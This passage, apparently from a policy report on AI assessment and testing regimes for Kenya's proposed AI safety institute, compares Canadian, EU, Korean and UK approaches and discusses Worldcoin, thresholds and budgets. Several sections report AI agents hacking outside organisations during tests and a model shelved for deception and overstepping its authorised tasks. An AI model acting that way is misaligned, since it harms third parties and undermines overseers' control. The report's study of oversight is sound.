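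A department that gets at least 80% of the points for reducing risk can take 15% off its risk score. Suppose a benefits system scores 95 for risk, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it in Level III (high impact). If the department gets 62 points for reducing risk, the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II, but with 61 points it stays in Level III.

Cut-offs always produce cases like this. A worse problem is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer is unknown. If the department didn't know the answers to risk questions worth 11 points, the same system would score 84 and fall into Level II without any improvement. A Kenyan version should treat an unknown risk as a high one.

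The EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses a high-risk system for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A European lender, for example, would have to describe how it will use the system, whom the system could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the lender will do if something goes wrong. The assessment does not produce a score. The lender must send the results to a regulator but has no duty to publish them or to consult the people affected.

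For KAISI, the European contents look better than the Canadian score because an assessor can test a written account of the harms. Canada is better on openness, because the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to release the final results before a system goes into production.

### Whether assessments change decisions

There is little evidence on this. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported early on that Canadian departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board, the body that had created the requirement. It also reported criticism that a questionnaire is a weak way to evaluate a system and that the score leaves room for interpretation. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team in charge considers the process a work in progress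 and has changed its scoring over time.

Departments have published more assessments since then. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance work gives a risk score of 30, which puts the system in Level 1. At that level, the department didn't need peer review or have to give notice. The department's own answers determined how much scrutiny it would get from others, though the result may well have been right.

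Publishing an assessment doesn't show whether it changed anything. Canada could find out fairly easily, because departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. Comparing the two would show which risks the department had reduced between them, but departments only have to publish the second. The EU's version is too new to have much of a record.

### What Kenya's Data Protection Act already requires

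Section 31 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act*, on the official website Kenya Law, requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. A lender may therefore have to assess its software even without a specific AI law. The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to deal with them. The company must submit it to the regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, 60 days before the processing starts.

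*The Data Protection (General) Regulations*, also on Kenya Law, list the kinds of processing that count as high-risk. The list includes automated decisions that use profiling or algorithms and have legal or similarly significant effects, which would cover most loan scoring. It also includes a change that may increase the risk, so a lender that started to read applicants' text messages might need a new assessment.

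This is already a pre-deployment assessment with statutory backing, but if the regulator doesn't respond within 60 days, the law treats the assessment as approved and the company may go ahead. A regulator with too few staff will therefore approve systems that nobody has examined. Publication is optional, so outsiders may never find out. KAISI could help by testing the riskiest systems during the 60 days, if the regulator agreed to share the files.

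The Act also gives people rights over decisions that a computer makes alone. If such a decision significantly affects applicants, the lender must tell them about it in writing, and they can ask the lender to reconsider it or to take a new decision that isn't solely automated. A lender might argue that these duties don't apply because a loan officer reviews every refusal. The planted errors would help to settle that argument. If the officer approved all 40 wrong refusals, the lender would struggle to show that a person had made the decisions.

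### The Worldcoin case

Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency and digital identity project. Its operators scanned people's irises with a device called the Orb and gave them tokens worth about 7,000 Kenyan shillings, or $50. They began collecting data in Kenya as early as 31 May 2021, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*. Kenyan law required an impact assessment because the project processed biometric data.

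The court's judgment, the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), sets out what the regulator did:

- **March 2022:** It discovered the collection, about ten months after it had begun.
- **June 2022:** The company's lawyers sent an impact assessment. The regulator found the legal basis and consent inadequate, and told the company to restrict processing for 60 days or until it showed a lawful basis.
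- **September 2022:** The lawyers wrote that their clients would carry on regardless. The next day's date is on a certificate registering one of the companies as a data controller.
- **May 2023:** The regulator told the companies to stop collecting sensitive data immediately.

The project held a large public launch that July anyway. CIPIT reports that over 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week. The authorities suspended the project in August and cancelled the companies' registrations in September.

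The company produced an assessment over a year late, and the regulator never accepted it. In May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled that Worldcoin had failed to carry out the assessment the law required. She also found that the tokens had undermined people's consent, that the companies had sent data abroad without showing that they met the legal conditions, and that nobody had obtained the necessary approval for the Orb. She prohibited further collection without an adequate assessment or through consent bought with cryptocurrency, and gave the companies seven days to destroy the data.

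The regulator confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). That was more than eight months after the ruling. Deleting the scans may not remove their influence on the company's software, since the company had described the first phase of the project as a field test for machine learning.

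An assessor could have found some of the worst problems by spending a morning at a sign-up point. According to the judgment, operators installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. IAPP's *Worldcoin case a watershed moment for data protection in Kenya* reports that the privacy notice was in English, not Kiswahili, although English is the main language of less than 4% of Kenyans. Many more speak it as a second language, but the assessor could have checked whether people understood the notice by asking a few in the queue to explain it.

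The regulator identified the problems in June 2022, but the company ignored it for most of a year, so the regulator's main failure wasn't a lack of expertise. KAISI would face the same difficulty if it produced good findings and nobody acted on them.

Kenya's courts have also enforced the requirement against the government. University of Copenhagen's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* reports that the High Court paused the Maisha Namba digital identity scheme until it complied with the Act. The pause ended in August 2024, and the scheme had issued 1.7 million cards by July 2026, according to Diarra's *Kenya’s Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* (2026). An impact assessment can therefore delay a large project in Kenya if somebody goes to court, but the delay does not show whether the assessment made the identity scheme safer.

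### Who should judge ethics

Engineers are good at finding out whether a system leaks data, but they have no special authority or electoral mandate to decide whether a lender should be allowed to read people's text messages. Choosing which subjects to check is also political. Amnesty International Kenya's *AI Bill- Child Online Protection Memorandum* (2026), a joint submission with Watoto Watch Network, objected that the Bill had no provision to protect children from the particular harms of AI.

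Companies worry instead about inconsistent enforcement. The law firm Bowmans argues that the proposed Commissioner's broad powers could lead to it. Bowmans isn't neutral, since it represented Worldcoin's makers in their dealings with the regulator, but vague ethical rules would make inconsistency likely. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that industry leaders think self-regulation is already established, but the Worldcoin case is a strong argument against relying on it.

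The usual reply is that a technical institute would check whether systems conform to rules set by others and would not judge ethics itself, much as a building inspector applies a fire code without deciding how much safety is worth. This defends KAISI well if somebody else writes the rules. It would work less well for the Commissioner, who would both write the guidelines and assess compliance with them. An advisory committee that included ethics experts, county nominees and civil society would review the guidelines, but the Commissioner would chair it and could ignore its advice.

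The reply also depends on the rules being more specific than they are. An assessor can't tell from a rule requiring "effective human oversight" whether catching 12 errors out of 40 is enough. If KAISI chose the pass mark itself, it would be making the kind of decision that critics say it has no right to make.

KAISI could avoid most of this problem by keeping the measurement separate from the standard. It would report that the officer caught 12 of 40 errors, and Parliament, a minister or a regulator would decide what share is acceptable, preferably before the test. CIPESA's proposal for a civil society seat on the Steering Committee makes most sense when people are choosing the standards. If nobody has set a standard, KAISI should publish the figure and say so.

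## From test results to a decision on release

After an assessment, the company that makes or uses an AI system still decides, in most cases, whether to go ahead with it. The European Union and South Korea have laws that back their assessments, but as of early December 2026 neither seems to have used them to fine a developer or block a model.

### What can follow a finding

The mildest consequence is private advice, which a company can ignore. The most severe is an order to withdraw a system that people already use. For the Nairobi lender, the possibilities would look like this:

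| Consequence | What it would mean for the lender | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The assessor explains which applicants the software wrongly refuses | Any tester |
| Published report | Customers and competitors see the same result | Any tester, unless a law or an access agreement prevents it |
| Conditions | The lender may use the software only within limits | A regulator with statutory powers, or a buyer through a contract |
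| Delay | The launch waits for a fix and a retest | The same |
| Refusal | The lender may not launch | A regulator whose approval the law requires, or a buyer for its own purchases |
| Withdrawal | The lender must stop using the software | A regulator or a court |

A body without statutory powers, such as AISI or the proposed KAISI, can impose only the first two. For anything stronger, it needs another authority to act, such as the Commissioner in Kenya's AI Bill or, in the case of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department. The company can impose any of these measures on itself, usually faster than an official could.

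Releasing a system with conditions is often the best choice when the evidence is mixed. An assessor could let the lender use new software for loans of up to 2,000 shillings, with a person reviewing every refusal, until the first 1,000 loans have come due. This would let the lender start using the software while the assessor collects repayment data that no test before launch could supply.

A delay should come with a list of what the lender has to fix and a date for the retest, because without them it has the same effect as a refusal, but nobody has had to justify it.

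### Setting the threshold before the test

Fixing the threshold before results arrive protects both the public and the company. By the time results arrive, the company has spent its money and may have announced a launch date, so a gap in a model's refusals that everyone would have called unacceptable a few months earlier can look tolerable. If the threshold is still open, officials can also tighten it to fail a company they dislike.

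The rule has to cover uncertain results too. Suppose the limit on the gap in false rejection rates is 8 percentage points, and the measured gap is 5, with a 95% interval from 1 to 9. The lender passes if only the estimate must be below 8, but fails if the whole interval must be. The stricter rule requires stronger evidence that the gap is below the limit, which the lender can provide by supplying more data. With four times as many applicants and the same estimate, the interval would shrink to about 3 to 7 and the lender would pass.

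Some thresholds will turn out to be badly chosen, and a test may reveal a danger that no threshold covers. The decision-maker should be able to depart from the rule in such cases, but only if they publish their reasons.

### When the test is wrong

Even a good threshold can't prevent all errors. Suppose an institute assesses 100 systems, 10 of which have a serious defect. If its test catches 80% of the defective systems and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, it will miss two defective systems and flag nine sound ones.

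| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The test is useful because only 2.4% of the systems that pass are defective, compared with 10% of all systems. But more than half of the systems it flags are not defective.

#### If the institute can refuse release

An institute that refuses all 17 flagged systems stops eight defective ones and nine sound ones. This is worthwhile if a serious defect would do more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That is easily true in most cases if refusal delays a sound system by a few weeks, but it might not be if the ban is permanent, particularly for a small company with one product.

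The institute could therefore hold all 17 and give them a second test, then refuse only those that fail again. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it will flag about six of the eight defective systems but only about one of the nine sound ones. Nearly 90% of the refused systems would then be defective, but between three and four defective systems would reach the public instead of two.

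Companies will also want to retake tests they fail. If a defective system has a 20% chance of passing each independent attempt, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The institute should make companies show what they have changed before it tests again.

#### If it can only advise

Now suppose the institute can only advise, and companies follow its advice for half of the flagged systems, whether or not the systems are defective. Four defective systems stay off the market and six reach the public, including the two that the test missed.

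A company that wants to ignore the advice has a good argument, because a flag is more likely to be wrong than right. The institute's best answer is to report evidence that the company can check. A list of 12 applicants whom a lender's software refused because of the debts of their phone's previous owner is much harder to dismiss than a statement that the software failed a test. If the list is mistaken, the lender can show that.

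#### How common defects are

With the same test, the share of flags that are right depends on how many systems are defective. If 30 of the 100 were defective, the test would flag 24 of them and seven sound ones, so 77% of its flags would be right. If only one were defective, about one flag in 13 would be right. A body that can refuse release should therefore concentrate on systems it already has some reason to worry about.

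A real institute wouldn't know its error rates at first. It could estimate the catch rate by putting known defects into copies of sound loan software and counting how many its testers find. The catch rate is much harder to estimate for frontier models, because there are few of them and nobody has a reliable list of which ones were dangerous.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", the Commission's term for discussions with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. If these aren't enough, it can demand information, evaluate a model, request safety measures, and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough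 for a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

On paper, its right of access is very broad. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can require access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including everything the developer's own employees can reach. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which helps keep the tests secret.

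Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request measures that go as far as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. A developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. This is an advantage over the promises that developers have made to the American government, which are voluntary.

A developer doesn't need approval from the EU's AI Office to release a model. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the AI Act. A test result that shows a serious danger might not be enough if the developer has followed the rules.

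#### What it has enforced so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The most serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents hacked outside organisations during tests in the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.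 By then, the Commission had "only sent requests for information", according to its spokesperson.

Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the requests may already have changed how the companies run their tests. But nobody yet knows how the AI Office would use its strongest powers, or whether the courts would support it.

#### Dates for high-risk systems

An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The main dates, most of them from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are now:

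| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The Act's high-risk rules will therefore not apply to a European lender's scoring software for another year. National authorities will do most of the enforcing, and they have started slowly. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had given the Commission their market surveillance contact points, which were due in August 2025.

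### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, may be a more useful example for Kenya because it covers both a testing institute and rules for high-risk uses. The law calls these uses "high-impact AI" and includes loan screening and hiring among them. It gives the country's AI Safety Institute a legal basis as a research and testing body. The science ministry, not the institute, investigates breaches and can order a company to stop or correct them. Fines go up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so a large company would probably worry more about an order than a fine.

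South Korea's government chose to spend the first year of its AI Basic Act on guidance instead of fines. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reported that Amazon's cloud business (AWS) sees this as an example for other countries, though companies tend to favor laws that delay fines.

The guidance period ends in January 2027. In early December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for an extension because the detailed criteria still weren't final, and small companies and startups also said they weren't ready (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). In July, companies were already asking how to tell whether a system was high-impact (이데일리, 2026, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*).

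Objecting to fines under unfinished criteria is reasonable, but a second year of guidance won't help much unless the ministry also commits to a date for finishing the criteria. Kenya could avoid the problem by starting the grace period only when the criteria are ready.

### When the developer decides

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. The company had planned to release the model that October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

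This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on a bad result even when no law requires it to. The developer had complete access to the model and could stop the release without proving an infringement to anyone. The AI Office was still asking questions that autumn.

However, outsiders can't see what OpenAI's threshold was or whether earlier models only just passed. A developer can also change its threshold when a competitor releases something better. One shelved model shows that OpenAI's threshold can stop a release, but not that the threshold is high enough.

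In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff opinion is weaker evidence than a test, but it matters when almost nobody else has used the models. Governments can at least give these employees a way to report their concerns. The AI Office has a secure channel for reporting possible breaches of the Act, though an employee may be worried about a model that breaks no rule. In Britain, the debate over compulsory access is partly about how far to rely on developers' own judgement.

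### Models that never leave the company

Axios also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The summer's incidents support this, because the agents caused the damage during testing.

A check tied to release would miss such a model. The EU AI Act has this problem because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used before they reach the market "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities" (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models*, 2024). Lawyers therefore doubt that the Act covers the two incidents. However, people familiar with the matter cited in Stanciuc's article say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

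The word "sole" may matter, because a model that writes a company's commercial software is arguably doing more than research, even if no customer uses it directly. But a model that escapes in its first week of tests is harder to bring under the Act.

A better trigger for frontier models would be the first time a model gets internet access or becomes available to many staff. Developers change their internal models too often for a government to test every version, so a brief notice to the testing body could be enough for most of them. Full tests would be for models much more capable than the last one tested.

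The gap exists for ordinary software too. A Kenyan bank might build a tool that ranks its own employees for redundancy and never sell it or use it on customers. If "wide deployment" in the draft policy means use by the public, KAISI would never check the tool. The final text could instead require the check before a system first affects someone's job, loan or treatment.

### After approval

In the hypothetical case, two of the 83 systems that passed are defective, and the institute has to find them while they are in use. It helps if each approval covers only one version of a system and one use, and has an expiry date.

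#### Monitoring

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor how those systems perform after release. One reason is that some systems continue to learn, according to a passage reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the July amendment dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

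Loan defaults appear only when loans come due, so the Nairobi lender should also track refusals by group, complaints, and how often its staff overturn the software's decisions. It could agree in advance that if the refusal rate for rural applicants rises by more than 5 percentage points for two months running, a person will decide those applications until the lender knows why.

#### Incident reports

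Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*). The rules for incidents in testing are less clear. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. OpenAI later filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

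A Kenyan rule should explicitly cover incidents during tests and pilots. It could require the basic facts within three days and a full account later. The penalty should be for reporting late or not at all, because a company that expects a fine for every incident it reports will report fewer.

#### Retesting and reopened cases

A changed system needs at least a partial retest before its approval carries over. New information about a system can matter as much as a change to it. The Commission can reopen a closed case if a developer gave it misleading information or broke a binding commitment, or if the model's risks have changed significantly. KAISI would need a similar rule, because otherwise a lender that hid its worst results could keep its approval until the approval expired.

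#### Appeals

Nine of the 17 flagged systems are sound, so an institute that can refuse release needs a quick way to correct its mistakes. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents behind the findings and can later go to court. Anthropic, by contrast, had about 90 minutes to comply with the American order on Fable 5.

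A small Kenyan lender couldn't afford a procedure like the EU's. A retest within a few weeks, by people who hadn't worked on the first test, would suit it better. The hold would stay in place during the retest if the suspected defect could do serious harm.

Appeals usually protect the company, but the people a system harms may want to challenge an approval. Anyone can complain to the Commission about some AI systems. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain through a separate channel, and if their complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing the case. KAISI could give the same right to borrowers who think it has passed faulty software.

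## Staff, money and shared testing

A small institute in a middle-income country could check loan, hiring and health software by itself, because the work mainly takes skilled people and access to records. Testing frontier models as AISI does would far exceed its budget. KAISI would have to get frontier test results from other governments, universities and private testers, some of which depend on the companies whose models they test.

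### What the existing institutes spend

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) website lists £66 million in funding per financial year (about $89 million), more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1 billion worth of computing. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money is part of the wider package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If ministers spread the £120 million over three years, AISI's annual budget would rise by about 60%.

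In 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute that became CAISI, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual funding. CAISI has taken on far more testing since then, so its budget has probably changed.

Attaching an institute to an existing body can keep costs down. Singapore designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute, and Japan put its institute inside a public information technology agency. India chose a central hub that distributes work to universities and other research bodies. A university could provide KAISI with researchers and computers at low cost, though a lender might hesitate to send its loan records to a university.

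KAISI, by contrast, has no budget line.

### What KAISI could do alone

Suppose KAISI had ten testers, each available for 44 weeks a year, and one tester needed six weeks to fully assess a high-risk system. The team could complete about 73 assessments a year. If Kenya had 500 such systems, assessing each of them once would take almost seven years.

KAISI would do better to read companies' own reports first. Reading 500 reports at three days each would take 300 of the team's 440 working weeks, leaving time to test 23 systems properly. These numbers are invented, but any institute of this size would face the same choice. Even 23 tests a year could discourage careless work if lenders didn't know which of them would be tested next.

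Computing would be a small part of the cost. Ireri and colleagues put the price of leading closed models in early 2026 at $10 or more per million output tokens. The language test has 500 pairs of loan applications, and each application is submitted twice. At 1,000 tokens per reply, it would use 2 million output tokens and cost at least $20. Paying native speakers to write the applications would cost far more.

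The paper's own estimate is more pessimistic: a project needing 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month. But at $10 per million tokens, the bill would be $500. The $6,000 may be a yearly cost mislabeled as monthly, since $500 a month comes to $6,000 a year. Hardware is a bigger obstacle. The paper puts the price of refurbished equipment at $40,000 to $300,000 for the largest open-weight models, but only $4,500 to $9,000 for a mid-sized one.

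An institute can cut these costs by using a cheap model to mark the easy answers and an expensive one only for the hard ones. It can also use free software such as AISI's Inspect, which lets testers build an evaluation and rerun it with different languages or conditions.

For frontier testing, Kenya could probably buy the computers well before it could hire people who know enough about hacking or biological weapons.

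### The international network

Kenya was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, along with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. When Segun and colleagues described the network in August 2025, Kenya was its only African member and the only one without a dedicated institute.

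The network's joint tests let each country contribute what it knows best. In the ten-language exercise, which included Kiswahili, testers found that safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that an AI judge and human reviewers didn't always agree on whether an answer was safe. A Kenyan reviewer can judge the safety of a Kiswahili answer much better than a tester in London can. Another exercise, in 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

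KAISI could learn test methods this way, but it couldn't order a test from the network whenever a Kenyan hospital wanted to buy a new model. The most useful results may also stay private, since AISI and CAISI may not be free to tell Kenya what they learn about unreleased models.

If the final policy lets Kenya recognise voluntary foreign tests, KAISI could rely on them to assess a model's security and spend its own time examining how Kenyan companies use the model.

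### How much African governments already do

Segun and colleagues reported that only 11 of the 41 African countries measured (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The data come from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries and records evidence of government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state actors. Evidence in any one of these categories was enough for a country to be counted as active.

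This is a low bar, and some of the evidence that met it was not very concrete. Kenya was the only African country with evidence under all three headings, and part of that evidence was a digital masterplan that called for a future strategy to make AI safe. Ghana counted as a notable country while its government was still working on a policy framework.

The figure may also be too low for today. The index's researchers collected their evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, so they missed South Africa's 2024 draft framework and everything Kenya has done since. They also left out 13 of Africa's 54 countries. The share would have been 44% if all 13 had been active and 20% if none had been. Either way, most African countries had done nothing that the researchers could find, so the paper's broad conclusion holds for that period.

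The figure is weaker support for the paper's proposed African institute, because it shows a shortage of activity but not whether one shared institute would fix it better than several national ones. The paper's stronger argument for sharing is about computing. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, which makes it hard for any African group to run complex automated tests of frontier models.

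### A regional institute

Segun and colleagues want the institute to test locally developed models, study risks in the region, obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, and represent African priorities abroad. They also call for test sets in at least 25 African languages. A regional body is well suited to producing these test sets because countries that share a language, such as Kenya and Tanzania with Kiswahili, can share the cost.

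A regional institute would be poorly suited to testing loan software, because it would have no authority to demand a Nairobi lender's records, and the lender would need a legal basis under Kenya's Data Protection Act to send them abroad. KAISI would therefore still have to do its main job in Kenya. Governments would also have to agree on where to put the regional institute and who pays for it, which could take years.

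#### The centre in Eswatini

Eswatini has a new AI safety centre, but its test laboratory is still only proposed. The Eswatini Standards Authority and a company called AICE Africa launched the centre in Mbabane on 27 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The centre will start by modernising the authority's own operations, then expand into training, services for industry and regional cooperation. The laboratory would test systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure.

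The partners may eventually certify AI systems, but they say this depends on validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation. They are right to put these first, because a certificate based on an untested method could give a lender's customers false confidence.

The centre plans to draw on ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks. A lender could have excellent management procedures and still refuse too many creditworthy rural applicants, so KAISI shouldn't treat compliance with either standard as a bias test.

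The centre also intends to help businesses adopt AI. If it later certifies those businesses, it will be judging systems it helped to introduce. Using separate teams or barring the centre from certifying recent clients would reduce this conflict of interest.

#### Universities

The Eswatini partners expect universities to support research and training. Universities can also supply statisticians for bias tests and native speakers for language tests. Some of the expertise already exists. Ireri and several co-authors, for instance, belong to the ILINA Program and to an AI safety hub at the University of Cape Town.

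Academics have to publish and keep to a teaching calendar, so they are better suited to designing a test than to delivering a result three weeks before a launch. KAISI could pay a university to develop a method and then have its own staff apply it. It should ask whether the researchers also consult for lenders.

### The case for African tests of severe risks

Ireri and colleagues (February 2026) argue that tests designed for Western conditions can miss ways in which frontier AI could cause a disaster in Africa. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It defines a severe risk as one that would result in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in economic damage worth 5% of a country's GDP. The harm must also come suddenly and be something that wouldn't have happened without frontier AI.

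One proposal is to work backwards from past disasters. A tester takes a known catastrophe, such as an outbreak of mass violence, and identifies the source of danger, the weaknesses that let it do harm, and how many people it could reach. The tester then asks where frontier AI could have made the event much worse, and designs a test for that ability.

#### Why the threshold is relative

Leading developers define catastrophic damage in hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's GDP but more than 150% of Kenya's, which the paper puts at about $130 billion. Under the 5% rule, a loss of $6.5 billion in Kenya would count as severe. The rule is a good correction because, under the developers' definition, an AI system could ruin a small economy without the damage counting as catastrophic.

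The paper doesn't apply the same logic to deaths. Two thousand deaths count equally in Nigeria and in São Tomé and Príncipe, although the second country is about a thousand times smaller. The paper accepts a lower figure, in the hundreds, when the deaths happen within weeks.

#### Whether the conditions matter

The paper's best evidence is about infrastructure. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 needed for universal health coverage. A developer might show that its medical model is safe as long as a nurse checks the advice, but that result means little in a clinic where one nurse sees every patient and the connection drops twice a day. This is a practical concern because the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan in January 2026 to bring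 AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

The argument gives weaker support for separate African testing of the models themselves. The paper looks for distinctly African ways in which a model could fail to follow its developer's intentions and concludes that there probably aren't any. African conditions are more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere. A laboratory in London could therefore find many of these faults by adding power cuts and mixed-language requests to its tests, as the paper recommends, but it would still need someone in Africa to say which conditions are realistic.

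The paper suggests that AI specialists, who may be abroad, estimate what a model can do, while African health officials and conflict analysts estimate what would happen if somebody used it in Africa. KAISI could organise the second set of estimates with a few workshops.

Testers could check this argument by giving one model 300 medical cases under ordinary conditions, then the same cases with missing records, dropped connections and messages that switch between English and Kiswahili. If dangerous advice rose from 2% to 10%, developers would have a clear reason to change their tests. If it stayed near 2%, the case for special tests would look weaker, at least for medical advice.

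The definition also leaves out most of what KAISI would check. For example, a lender that wrongly refuses loans to thousands of farmers over five years does harm, but too gradually and on too small a scale to meet the definition.

This paper and the one by Segun and colleagues both conclude that Africa needs more testing capacity of its own. The two are not fully independent, because Cecil Abungu, Stephanie Kasaon and Jonathan Shock worked on both.

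### Help from governments and companies

Britain supported the drafting of Kenya's AI policy and, with Canada's International Development Research Centre, supported Shock's contribution to the paper on severe risks. Kenya is also working with Britain, Australia and others on a declaration about AI safety, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said the effort would focus particularly on protecting children.

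British help could give KAISI training and test tools that it couldn't quickly develop itself. The main risk is that KAISI would copy the priorities of a body that tests frontier models and doesn't deal with bias. Kenya can limit this risk by deciding what it wants to test before it asks for help.

#### Kenya's declaration with Anthropic

On 22 September 2026 Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic in New York. According to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026), it covers skills, research, "AI safety and evaluation", and uses of AI in government, education and health. Ministries and agencies can build their own programmes under it. Kenyan law will govern any use of government data, and Kenya keeps its existing authority over its public data.

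Elizabeth Kelly, who signed for Anthropic, was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. She knows what a new testing body needs, but she now represents a company whose models such a body might test.

Kenya signed a responsible AI declaration with Anthropic days after the company's threat report named the country (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). A developer can see some misuse of its models that no government can, so regular warnings from Anthropic might be more useful to Kenya than free access to its products.

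But if Anthropic trained KAISI's staff and paid for their computing, and the Nairobi lender's scoring system ran on an Anthropic model, even a fair report that cleared the system would look suspect. KAISI should publish any such support, keep the people who manage it away from assessments, and avoid depending on one company for anything it couldn't replace within a few months. The Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry will coordinate the cooperation, while the information ministry is drafting the policy that would create KAISI, which gives some separation if the arrangement lasts.

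Rich countries accept company support too. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is up to twice the government's own investment, which Hürriyet Daily News put at £100 million.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

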